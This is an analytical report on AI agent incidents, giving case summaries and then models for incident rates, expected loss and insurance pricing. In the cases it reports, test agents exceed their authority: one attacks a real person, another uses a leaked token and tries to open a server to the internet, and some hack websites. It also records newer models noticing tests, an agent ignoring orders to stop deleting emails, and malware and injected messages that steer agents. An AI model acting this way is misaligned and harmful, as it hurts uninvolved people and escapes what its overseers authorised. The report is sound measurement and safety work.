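The institute later replayed the situation and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make it attack less often, even though the model often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. A clearer description of the test's limits therefore probably wouldn't have been enough to prevent the attack, but an agent with no internet connection couldn't have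 reached the maintainer. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, so they may behave differently when they believe the target is real.

OpenAI's models also exceeded their authority during the institute's tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside companies and used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. It also tried to make a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The attempt failed, and there is no evidence that anyone outside connected to the server. The leaked token is a small example of how one agent's carelessness can expand what another agent can do.

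ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the two companies blamed the incidents during their testing largely on minor operational mistakes that left agents connected to the internet, and on tasks that were too hard or impossible.

### Stolen credentials and a poisoned tool

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It held credentials for many of those companies' accounts at Salesforce, a service that stores sales and support records. Attackers stole the credentials from Drift's owner, Salesloft, and used them to copy data out of Salesforce between 8 and 18 August 2025. Google's security researchers, who investigated the thefts, said more than 700 organisations might be affected.

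The attackers used the permission that customers had granted to the agent, so they did not have to deceive the model, as in Forever Security's extension attack. The case is also an example of a common shock, a single fault or attack that hits many agents at once because they share a model or supplier. Each customer decided separately to connect Drift, but they all depended on how well one company protected its keys.

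The attackers searched the stolen records for passwords and access keys, which people sometimes paste into support requests. Cloudflare, an internet security company, found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen records. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them. Replacing the tokens prevented further damage, but the attackers still had the customer records.

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's credentials on 20 August, 12 days after the thefts began. The copying had already ended when it was detected that day. An investigation later found that the intruder had been inside Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. Detecting the intruder in the spring might have protected all the customers.

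On 26 August 2025, a different attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a free tool that developers trusted for building software and downloaded several million times a week. These versions searched developers' computers for passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets, then posted what they found in public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts. If a coding agent such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI was installed, the malicious program also instructed it to help look for valuable files.

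The security company Wiz estimated that the first stage affected about 1,700 users and exposed more than 2,000 distinct secrets. Over the following days, the attacker used stolen credentials to make about 6,700 private repositories public. The poisoned versions were available for only about five hours, but the damage continued because the stolen credentials kept working until their owners replaced them.

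This attack probably did not need coding agents, because the malicious program already had the same access to files as the person who installed it and could search them itself. Some agents also refused the request. Agents would matter more in an attack where they had access to something the malicious program could not reach, such as a logged-in browser or a company database.

### When an undo button helps

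The six cases with a known delay show how much the chance of reversing the damage depended on what kind of damage it was.

| Case | Time before the harm was noticed or stopped | What could be reversed | What could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | 10 minutes at most | The deletion | The disruption to rental firms |
| Hugging Face | About 8 days for OpenAI | Control of servers, by rebuilding them | The copying of private data |
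| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days for OpenAI, 84 for the agency | The test file | The reading of non-public files |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 67 to 96 days | Nothing of value to recover | The payment itself |
| Drift | 12 days | Access, by cancelling credentials | The copying of customer records |
| Nx | About 5 hours for the poisoned versions | Access, by replacing credentials | The exposure of secrets and private code |

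An undo works only if someone notices the problem before the time limit runs out. Railway's 48-hour limit would be ample for an accident like the one at PocketOS, where the owner's business stopped working. Neither that limit nor keeping backups for 30 days would have been long enough for a change that nobody noticed until two months later.

Accidents that break something tend to be noticed quickly because somebody needs the thing that broke. If an agent discloses a file by copying it, the original stays in place and its owner may never find out. Deletion is therefore easier to make safe than disclosure. A provider can delay the deletion and keep a backup, and the customer will usually report the loss. A backup can't undo a disclosure, so the main protection is to limit what the agent can read or where it can send it.

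Faster detection still helps after a disclosure if the stolen material includes credentials, because replacing a password within an hour limits the thief to an hour of access. Learning of a theft of medical records after an hour is not much better than learning after a month, because the records can't be made private again, though the thief may have had less time to take more.

"Irreversible" is a poor label for a whole incident, because some of the effects may be reversible. At PocketOS, the Saturday was lost for good even though the deletion was reversible. A company that wants to estimate severity would do better to record reversible and irreversible effects separately, along with how long restoration took.

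### What case reports can't show

Bouke's study is the most systematic attempt to compare such incidents. It covers 22 incident reports from January 2025 to September 2026 and separates two things that case reports usually mix together. The chance that an agent causes an unauthorised effect on a given attempt is

e = a × b

where a is the chance that the agent tries something outside its authority, and b is the chance that its environment lets the attempt succeed. Training mainly reduces a, while permissions and isolation mainly reduce b. Halving either one halves e. If an agent oversteps on 2% of attempts and half of those get through, e is 1%, and a company could reduce it to 0.5% by tightening permissions without any change to the model.

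In 20 of the 22 incidents, the environment allowed the unauthorised effect. This supports the view that loose permissions contribute to most published incidents, but it is weak evidence of how often environments stop agents in general. If a wrong key fails and the agent gives up, there is usually nothing to report. Published incidents are mostly attempts that succeeded, so b will look close to 1 among them even if most attempts fail.

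Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* is voluntary, and IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) explains that the company prioritises new mechanisms, changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. Those priorities are sensible for researchers who want to learn how agents fail, but they also mean that repeats of a familiar incident, such as an agent misusing a key, may never be published. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, several times the number of cases it has published.

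Some cases became public only because outsiders found them. OpenAI did not confirm that a group of its agents had hijacked a German wiki until Reuters reported it, according to a September article by Nolan (2026). *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026), published later that month, describes undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites, a US data site and the University of New Mexico. OpenAI gets more attention here than other developers partly because it has published more and outsiders have examined it more closely. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing.

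Many accounts also come from someone with an interest in the outcome. Crane was an angry customer who had contacted lawyers, and Railway was defending its product. The evidence on the Hugging Face attack is better because METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published their own investigation of the agents' behaviour. In the Medicare case, the finding that no patient records were read came from OpenAI's own review, though Australian officials began a forensic investigation.

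Security companies sometimes have to guess how much damage an attack did. In September 2025 Koi Security found that an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark secretly sent its author a copy of every message. The server had about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi assumed that a fifth of these led to active use, which gave 300 affected organisations, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Its estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day depends almost entirely on those assumptions. Nobody published a count of the people harmed.

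The best-known 2026 cases also happened in unusual circumstances. The Hugging Face, Medicare, wallet and UK AI Security Institute incidents all involved tests, with at least some of the normal safeguards missing or switched off. They are good evidence of what capable agents can do with internet access and a hard task. An ordinary customer's agent has more safeguards, but it may also have access to a real business's systems, as the one at PocketOS did.

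None of these reports gives an incident rate. Dividing OpenAI's 19 cases by the billions of runs in its review wouldn't give a reliable one, because the company chose which cases to publish and hadn't finished looking for others. The PocketOS incident can't be turned into a rate either, because nobody knows how many other agents found a key that could delete a company's database and didn't use it.

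## Whether incidents rise with use

Measuring whether AI agents are getting safer means dividing the number of incidents by the amount of use, but no public source counts both for agents. The closest attempt covers all generative AI, which is mostly chatbots. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) estimated that incidents grew about 100% a year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew about 350% a year.

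### Four times the incidents, twenty times the use

The estimate compares two indices. The incident index averages four series:

- generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from news reports
- lawsuits involving generative AI
- OpenAI's records of complaints received, content it acted against and material it reported to a US child protection centre
- Anthropic's records of accounts it banned and material it reported to the same centre

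The usage index averages the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text models processed, and business spending on model access. Spending has double weight because the other measures mostly reflect consumers. Trout and colleagues set each series to 1 in 2023 where they had data, so the indices show growth rather than the number of incidents per use.

| Index | 2023 | 2025 |
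|---|---|---|
| Use | 1 | 19.26 |
| Incidents | 1 | 3.77 |
| Incidents per unit of use | 1 | 0.20 |

Incidents growing 100% a year quadruple in two years, while use growing 350% a year multiplies by 4.5 annually and rises about twentyfold over the same period. Incidents per use therefore fall by about 80%, even though total incidents rise.

The total damage also depends on severity:

total damage = use × incidents per use × average damage per incident

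If severity stays the same, total damage rises fourfold (20 × 0.2). Total damage falls only if average severity drops by more than three quarters. If the average incident cost $1,000 in 2023, for example, it would have to cost less than $250 in 2025. If severity doubles because agents have gained wider permissions, total damage rises eightfold, even though each use is much less likely to go wrong.

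### Doubts about the falling rate

Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio leaving out each series in turn, then each pair. It fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, leaving only the companies' own records, which have large gaps in 2023. The result therefore doesn't depend on any single series, but it holds only if at least one of the two that rely on outsiders noticing and publicizing harm is included.

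The gaps probably affected the size of the fall too. Without the AI Incident Database, Trout and colleagues put the incident index at 5.94 instead of 3.77, but removing one series from a plain average of four could raise it to about 5.03 at most. They acknowledge that three yearly points are too few to establish a statistical trend. The 80% figure is better read as "a large fall" than as a precise measurement.

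A more basic problem is that the index doesn't reliably measure harm. It rises when Anthropic bans an account before its owner harms anyone, but doesn't change when a coding agent deletes a company's files and the company doesn't disclose it.

The incident rate for agents could even have risen. Suppose agents make up 5% of all use and start with the same incident rate as other uses. If their rate then doubles while the rate for other uses falls by 90%, the overall rate still falls by about 80%.

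The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. An 80% fall over two years would average about 56% a year. Trout and colleagues suggest that OpenAI got better at finding violations, which would hide some of the improvement.

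If people reported the same share of incidents in 2023 and 2025, say one in ten, under-reporting wouldn't distort the growth rate. To explain the whole fall, that share would have had to drop to a fifth of its 2023 level. A drop that large is possible for minor errors, since a chatbot inventing a fact is no longer news, but less likely for harm serious enough to cause a lawsuit.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business that carried out the analysis. A falling incident rate combined with growing maximum losses suits such a company, because it makes AI look both insurable and in need of insurance. Trout's many co-authors include staff of insurers, universities and AI developers, but they don't necessarily endorse every claim. The report explains its method and the method's weaknesses in detail, which makes the conflict of interest less worrying.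 Use of generative AI has likely grown faster than publicly known incidents, but the analysis shows little about agents.

### Whether the worst incidents are getting worse

Trout and colleagues argue that the largest losses are growing. Their first example is Air Canada's chatbot, which in 2022 invented a refund policy that the airline later had to honour. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company, Wolf River Electric, was suing Google over false statements in AI search results that it said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. They expect larger losses in 2026 from a growing number of lawsuits over deaths, each of which might settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

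Wider permissions are a good reason to expect such a trend, and Trout and colleagues also cite experiments in which models' capabilities improved faster than their reliability. But the sequence of cases is weak evidence for the trend. The alleged harm in every case came from what an AI system told people, so the cases don't show that wider permissions increased the damage. A claim in a lawsuit also doesn't prove that a loss occurred.

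Where the list starts also matters. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, so a list that included self-driving cars would have started with a death. Among the agent cases described earlier, the theft of Drift's credentials in 2025 may have affected more than 700 organisations, and none of the 2026 cases is confirmed to have affected as many.

More incidents also make a record loss more likely by chance, even if the typical incident is no more severe. Suppose each incident has a constant 1-in-1,000 chance of costing over $10 million. The chance of at least one such loss is then 22% in a year with 250 incidents and 63% in a year with 1,000. The share of incidents above a fixed cost would be a better measure of whether severity is rising than the largest loss, but few public records include costs.

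Most of the evidence that incidents involving agents are becoming more severe is about the agents' behaviour. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the US security think tank IST, rates the summer 2026 incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute at Level 2 on IST's scale of loss-of-control risk. The rating is based on conduct such as deception and taking resources without authorisation, and doesn't measure the damage these agents did.

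### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) listed 148 new entries for May to July 2026. Atherton's earlier roundups listed 101, 108 and 109 for the three previous quarters.

Those quarterly figures show when editors added entries, not when the incidents happened. The latest batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo because Atherton, who edits the database, searched local media there for incidents. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

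Only 11 of the 148 entries fall under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and some of those involve criminals using AI as a tool. In one attack on an AI system, someone reportedly used a Morse code message to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. In another case, with no attacker, an OpenClaw agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails despite her orders to stop.

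Another 18 entries involve robots, vehicles and other physical systems. In one, a humanoid robot reportedly kicked a boy at a demonstration in Xinjiang. Physical systems have more entries than software agents even though far fewer of them are in use. One likely reason is that bystanders see a crash in the street, while a company can choose not to disclose that an agent deleted a file.

Much of the database concerns neither agents nor robots. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the database's entries, the most common purpose of the AI systems was making deepfake videos. Someone caused the harm intentionally in 51% of incidents. Growth in the total may therefore reflect fraud more than changes in what agents are permitted to do.

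The OECD's count is much larger because software collects the entries from news in many languages. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, up from about 17,629 in mid-September and about 19,011 in mid-November. The total can also fall. When the newest entries were dated 16 September, the monitor showed about 17,048, down from two days earlier.

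From mid-September to early December, the monitor's total grew by roughly 740 a month. Stanford HAI gives a monthly peak of 435 for January 2026, but that figure excludes hazards, which the monitor's total includes, so the difference between the two doesn't show a jump in incidents. A hazard can be just a warning. Recent entries include Elon Musk's view that AI could cause human extinction and the Greek prime minister's advice to students about deepfakes. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is also an entry in the monitor, about a news report that incidents were rising.

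The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share can drop just because journalists write more about AI companies' profits, so it doesn't show that incidents have fallen per use.

The report behind that OECD entry came from the Loss of Control Observatory, which focuses on AI systems that ignore instructions or escape their users' control. The observatory recorded more than 300 cases in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. Eastern Eye reports that it had recorded more than 1,600 cases in 2026 by late August. The observatory relies on posts on X, mostly by software developers. July's increase could reflect worse behaviour by AI systems, more use of them, or more interest in such stories after the attack on Hugging Face, and a count of posts isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

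Surveys don't depend on news and social media. Stanford HAI and McKinsey found that 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Incidents may have become more frequent at organisations that already had them, but the survey doesn't show how much more those organisations were using AI, or whether agents were involved.

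### A vendor's 188 cases without an attacker

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Some were accidents, and in others the agent exceeded its authority. Cyera sells software for protecting data from agents, so it has a commercial interest in a high count.

If the cases are genuine, PocketOS was not an isolated accident. But the cases can't show how common such accidents are without a count of the tasks agents performed. A total of 188 cases would be a rate of nearly 2% in 10,000 tasks, but about one in 530,000 in 100 million. The cases also can't show whether accidents do more harm than attacks, because a developer may willingly post about an agent's mistake while a company hides a break-in.

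Enkrypt AI, another security vendor, has clearer rules for its *Agent Incident Registry*. The registry records what each agent could access, whether a safeguard worked and whether anyone suffered real harm. It includes researchers' demonstrations but doesn't count them as harm. Each record needs a source that Enkrypt AI has retrieved and a quotation confirming the event. Applying the same rules to Cyera's 188 cases would show how many caused real losses, though it still wouldn't give an incident rate.

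### Reporting rules that would give a rate

Current laws require developers to report only some of the data needed to calculate an incident rate. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 make developers report incidents to authorities, but only the most serious ones, according to TIME. OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) proposes 29 criteria that would make reports from different countries easier to compare. Calculating a rate would also require developers to publish how much people use their agents.

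The most useful figure would be the number of tasks agents attempted, broken down by what the agents were permitted to do and whether a person approved their actions. Developers could then report incidents in the same categories, which would give an incident rate for each. A rate for agents that can delete company data would be far more informative than an average that includes millions of chatbot requests for recipes.

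The reports would also need to include the number of attempts an agent made at each task. Suppose that on every attempt an agent has a 1% chance of completing an unauthorised action and a 1% chance of finishing the task properly, and that either outcome ends the task. Under Bouke's model, about 9% of tasks end in an unauthorised action if the agent gets up to ten attempts, and about 32% if it gets up to fifty. The rate per task more than triples, even though the chance on each attempt stays at 1%.

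Bouke also wants developers to record attempts that a safeguard blocked and tasks that an agent safely abandoned. Of 102 published safety evaluations, only 20 recorded both unauthorised effects and safe stops, and none reported everything needed to estimate the full model.

Some of the necessary evidence is private. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public reports omit an agent's reasoning and browser history, which could help investigators explain what went wrong. Trout and colleagues propose a NIST database of anonymous, voluntary reports, modelled on NASA's system for aviation, along with mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. The News International reports in *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) that the Loss of Control Observatory has also called for companies to monitor and disclose serious cases.

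Insurers could help measure severity by pooling their claims. Trout and colleagues describe how malpractice insurers did this for anaesthesia in the United States. Death and permanent brain damage accounted for 56% of claims in the 1970s and 32% by the 1990s. Insurers can use such a share to tell whether the mix of incidents is becoming less severe, even when nobody knows the total number of operations, but not to tell how often operations go wrong.

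Reports and claims depend on someone noticing the harm. Developers could partly address this by checking a random sample of agent runs every quarter, using the same method each time. A rise in recorded incidents would then be less likely to result from publicity or better searching. Random checks work best for fairly common incidents. If a severe incident happens once in a million tasks, a check of 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding none, so regulators would still need mandatory reports to track the rarest and most damaging cases.

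## Models that turn deployment growth into expected loss

Until regulators collect reports like these, anyone who wants to estimate the yearly cost of attacks on agents has to build the figure from its parts. The simplest calculation multiplies four numbers:

expected yearly loss = agents × hostile encounters per agent × chance of success × average loss

Suppose 1 million agents each have 10 hostile encounters a year, meaning occasions when an agent reads an attacker's instructions. If each encounter has a 0.1% chance of leading to a successful attack, and a successful attack costs $500 on average (the average loss), the expected total is 10,000 successful attacks and $5 million in losses a year.

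Suppose the number of agents grows 4.5-fold, about the yearly growth Trout and colleagues estimated for generative AI use overall. Suppose also that better models halve the attack success rate, while wider permissions double the average loss.

| Input (all values invented) | Before | After | Evidence that could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1 million | 4.5 million | Usage logs and product user counts |
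| Hostile encounters per agent per year | 10 | 10 | Developers' records of blocked injections |
| Chance of success | 0.1% | 0.05% | Attack contests and developers' tests |
| Average loss | $500 | $1,000 | Insurance claims and incident reports |
| Expected yearly loss | $5 million | $22.5 million | |

The expected loss per agent is $5 before and after, because the lower success rate and the higher average loss cancel out. Total damage rises 4.5 times only because there are more agents, so a company that kept the same number of agents would expect no change in its own losses.

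Some conclusions don't depend on the invented starting values, such as the first year's loss. If the number of agents grows 4.5 times and the average loss per successful attack doubles, developers have to cut the attack success rate by a factor of nine, or about 89%, to keep the total loss constant.

The formula covers only attacks. For accidents and cases where an agent exceeds its authority, the middle two inputs become the number of tasks per agent and the chance that a task causes damage. The two totals need separate calculations.

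### Filling in the inputs

Usage logs and user counts give a rough idea of how many agents there are, although many cover only one company or include people who never use the agent. The number of hostile encounters is much harder to estimate. Developers could count the injections their filters catch, but that would leave out the ones the filters miss.

Tests supply attack success rates, such as the 0.2% per attempt that Anthropic measured for Claude Opus 5 on one benchmark. But an estimate of expected loss needs a success rate measured on the same kind of attack that it counts. Most hostile text on the web may be crude, so multiplying a count of it by a skilled contestant's success rate would overestimate the loss.

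Trout and colleagues note that public incident databases rarely if ever include exact costs, so they suggest estimating the average loss from insurers' private records and the cost of similar incidents without AI. A data breach caused by an agent, for example, may cost about as much as one caused by an employee.

The average loss must also be taken over successful attacks, not over agents. Suppose 90% of the million agents are well guarded, with a 0.05% chance that an attack succeeds and a loss of $100 if it does. The other 10% have a 0.55% chance and a loss of $4,100. The averages across all agents are still 0.1% and $500, which would give an expected loss of $5 million. Calculating the two groups separately gives $23 million, nearly all of it from the poorly guarded agents. Real users may well divide this way, since people who grant broad permissions may also turn on auto-approve.

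### The expected-harm identity

Banks have a similar formula for bad loans. They multiply the probability that a borrower defaults by the share of the debt they would lose and the amount the borrower would owe. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt this to a single agent's session of work. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper gives only their own views. Their version is

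expected harm = probability of harmful action × severity × blast radius

If each step has a chance h of a harmful action, the probability of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the chance that nobody detects and repairs it in time. Blast radius includes unused permissions, much as banks count an unused credit line because a borrower in trouble may draw on it before defaulting.

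Suppose an agent can alter 1,000 customer records, and each wrong record costs $10. Someone detects the error in time in 90% of cases and can repair it in 80% of those, so 72% of the harm is recoverable and the expected severity is $2.80 per record. If h, the probability of a harmful action at each step, is 0.001 and the session has 100 steps, the probability of at least one harmful action is 9.5% and the expected harm is about $270. If the agent discloses the records instead of altering them, nobody can repair the harm, and the expected harm rises to about $950.

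Under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, doubling the number of steps slightly less than doubles the probability of harm when h is small. With h at 0.001, the probability is 9.5% for 100 steps and 18.1% for 200. This contradicts their statement that the probability rises more than proportionally. When h is constant, as the formula assumes, the probability can never more than double, because a session in which both halves go wrong counts only once. It could rise faster if h increased during the session, for instance because the agent collected more credentials as it worked.

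The warning against multiplying separate averages is better supported. A single attack can make a harmful action more likely, suppress the warnings that would allow a repair, and extend the agent's reach. The simulation covered 500,000 sessions of 12 steps each, with an attack in 3% of sessions. In the simulation, an attack raised the chance of a harmful financial action from 0.4% to 18% per step, cut the recoverable share from 85% to 25%, and multiplied the blast radius by 2.5.

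Multiplying the separate averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the simulated average was $1,775. Attacks accounted for 98% of the 1% of sessions with the largest losses. Nagaraj and Lee chose these inputs for illustration, so the size of the gap means little. It is credible that multiplying averages underestimates losses, because real attackers also choose valuable targets and try to hide what they take.

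### When a few losses make up most of the total

An average loss of $500 could mean that nearly every attack costs about $500, or that most cost very little and a few cost a fortune. Losses of the latter kind are heavy-tailed. A common way to describe them is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

(m ÷ x)^α

Here m is the smallest possible loss and α is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. With an index of 1.5, losses above any given amount are about 32 times as common as losses above ten times that amount. If the average loss is $500, half of all attacks cost less than about $265, but the largest of 10,000 attacks typically costs about $99,000.

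The typical largest loss grows in proportion to the number of incidents raised to the power 1/α. In the growth example, successful attacks rise 2.25-fold, from 10,000 to 22,500. With α = 1.5, the typical largest loss grows by a factor of 2.25^(1/1.5), or about 1.7, to $170,000 if severity per incident stays the same. If every loss also doubles, the typical largest loss is about $340,000.

An index of 1 or less has a stranger consequence, because the distribution then has no finite average. Any set of recorded losses has an average, but it tends to rise as the set grows, since sooner or later one new loss outweighs most of the earlier ones put together. The total loss also grows faster than the number of incidents. With an index of 0.74, 2.25 times as many incidents make both the typical largest loss and the typical total about three times as big. (Some studies report the inverse of α, so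 that a larger number means a heavier tail, as *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) does.)

### What studies of cyber losses found

Several estimates of the tail index for cyber losses are below 1. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) gives a range of 0.6 to 0.7 from earlier research. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) analysed 3,792 losses from 2008 to 2020 and got estimates mostly below 0.5. Malicious data breaches in that sample had a median cost of $530,000 and a mean of about $25 million.

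Those 3,792 losses were under 3% of the events in the database, because the rest lacked a cost or details of the company. If large losses are more likely to become public, the sample makes the tail look heavier than it is.

More recently, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) counted victims rather than dollar losses in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, partly because insurance payments stop at the policy limit and so hide the full cost of large losses. They used an AI model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that each hit at least two organisations. The best-fitting tail index was about 0.74, which means an event with ten times as many victims is only about 5.5 times rarer.

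From this, Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data, costing perhaps $200 billion, would happen once every 206 years on average. The estimate has a standard deviation of 621 years, so the true interval could be very different. The lognormal distribution, which has rarer extreme events and a finite average, fitted the data at least as well.

*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that no dataset can prove that an average is infinite. Analysts can cut the distribution off at a maximum loss, which is realistic for agents because an agent can't destroy more than its permissions let it reach, directly or through other systems.

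The choice of maximum then matters a great deal. Take a Pareto distribution with a smallest loss of $100, and count any loss above the maximum as equal to it:

| Maximum loss | Average loss with tail index 1.5 | Average loss with tail index 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $298 | about $5,000 |
| $10 million | $299 | about $10,300 |

If losses from agents resemble losses from other cyber incidents, a tenfold rise in the largest loss an agent can cause roughly doubles the average loss but leaves the typical loss unchanged. If the distribution has a lighter tail, meaning that very large losses are rarer, the same rise barely changes the average. In the first case, a company that widens its agents' permissions could double its expected loss without seeing any change in its everyday incidents.

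The cyber studies cover breaches, fraud and outages at companies, and were not designed to measure losses from agents. The losses from a hijacked browser agent on a home computer may be limited to one person's savings. Coding agents with a company's cloud credentials are a closer match to the incidents in these studies, since an attacker who controls one can do much of what an ordinary intruder does.

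### One fault in a shared model

In the first worked example, 1 million agents suffer an average of 10,000 successful attacks a year. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the yearly total will nearly always be between 9,800 and 10,200. Adding agents makes the total more predictable relative to its size, which is why insurers like to have many customers.

Now suppose the agents share one AI model, and each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that lets an attacker take $500 from every agent. The expected loss is still $5 million a year, but it now comes from a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing $500 million. Adding agents increases the size of that possible loss but not its probability.

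Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, express this as a formula. As the number of agents grows, the variance of the average loss per agent approaches

q(1 − q)(S − I)²

where q is the chance of a common shock, S is the expected loss per agent when one happens, and I is the expected loss when it doesn't. The number of agents does not appear. With a 1% chance of a $500 loss to everyone and no other losses, the standard deviation is about $50 per agent, ten times the expected loss, however many agents there are. With independent attacks on 1 million agents, it is about five cents.

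Nagaraj and Lee found a similar but smaller effect when only part of the risk was shared. They simulated 256 agents and calculated how much money per agent would cover all but the worst 1% of outcomes. The amount was $153 for independent agents and $782 for agents that shared an AI model.

Real agents depend on a few suppliers. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of deployments. If the three had equal shares, a fault at one could reach about 27% of all agents. Three cloud companies also supply about 60% of the computing, storage and networking that agents run on.

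Applications that use the same provider don't always share the same faults. Trout and colleagues point out that each provider offers several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most application developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps most when a model stops working, but an agent that is obeying an attacker may still seem to work normally, so nothing prompts its owner to switch.

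Using several providers also protects only partly, because the same attack can work on different models, as it did in Gray Swan's contest. Counting model providers leaves out common shocks that involve no fault in an AI model, such as the theft of Drift's credentials.

Trout and colleagues say that attacks able to hit nearly all agents at once exist only as demonstrations so far, and that developers' rapid updates shorten the time a weakness stays useful. This is somewhat reassuring about the present, but a short record with no catastrophe is weak evidence about an event expected once in 50 or 100 years.

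Harm can also pass from one agent to another, as in Zenity's WhatsApp attack. Nagaraj and Lee borrow a result from the study of epidemics. If each agent is connected to c others on average, and a compromised agent infects each of them with probability p, the outcome depends on c × p. Below 1, outbreaks stay small. Above 1, an outbreak can reach a share s of all agents, where

s = 1 − e^(−cps)

Suppose p is 8%. With 10 connections per agent, c × p is 0.8 and an outbreak dies out. With 20 connections, it is 1.6 and an outbreak can reach 64% of the agents, even though no single agent has become easier to infect. Dividing the agents into ten separate groups would limit an outbreak to about 6.4% of them, unless the attacker started in several groups at once.

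### Pricing insurance for agents

Insurers need a version of these calculations to set prices. Trout and colleagues propose calculating expected loss by multiplying severity, probability and exposure. The insurer then adjusts the result for the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk of common shocks, and divides by one minus its profit margin to get the price. In the first worked example, the expected loss was $5 per agent. If the insurer adds 50% for common shocks and wants a 10% margin, the price is $5 × 1.5 ÷ 0.9, or $8.33.

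One proposal is to measure exposure by how much a customer uses AI, since two companies with equal revenue may run very different numbers of agents. Insurers would estimate the probability of failure from tests on ordinary tasks until they have enough claims data. Deliberate attacks on the system would show how severe a failure could be.

Testers can prove that an agent is able to leak a customer list, but if they fail to make it empty a bank account, a more patient attacker may still succeed. Trout and colleagues' claim that such test attacks put an upper bound on severity is therefore too strong.

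Claims data will also leave out part or all of the largest losses, because insurers currently control the risk of common shocks by refusing to cover failures at AI providers and by limiting policies to tens of millions of dollars. These precautions are sensible in a new market, but insurers will later use the incomplete records to set prices.

Xu and colleagues propose a more detailed method. It prices each job from the customer, the task and the trace, which is the record of what the agent did. Fixed rules score every action for how irreversible it is, how far it reaches, how uncertain it is, when it happens, and how clearly the agent caused the result. Irreversibility multiplies the other scores, so an action that only reads data adds nothing. The expected claim is

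p × v × (1 − r) × expected payout

where p is the chance of a claim, v is a score for how clearly the loss traces back to the agent, and r is the share that the customer bears. The payout is the loss minus a deductible, up to a limit. If a $30,000 loss has a 2% chance, the deductible is $5,000 and the limit is $20,000, the payout is $20,000. With v at 0.8 and r at 10%, the expected claim is $288. The insurer then adds a charge based on the average of the worst 5% of losses.

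In a simulated set of 25,000 jobs, charging every customer the same price produced an average error of $17,700 per job, and pricing by trace reduced it to $569. Customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 under the single price. In a further simulation, they left because of this, which raised the price for those who remained.

Xu and colleagues wrote the rules that produced both the losses and the information used to price them, so the improvement is less impressive than it looks. An expert check left 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are reasonable but doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. On 5,000 real coding runs, the risk score ranked a riskier run above a safer one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

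Accurate prices alone did not reduce the damage. In 1,000 real coding runs with estimated losses, the average loss in the worst 5% fell by 72%, but only when the trace also triggered a review or another safeguard before a risky action. The insurer achieved this by reviewing about 19% of runs, while a panel of AI reviewers reviewed 51% for the same reduction.

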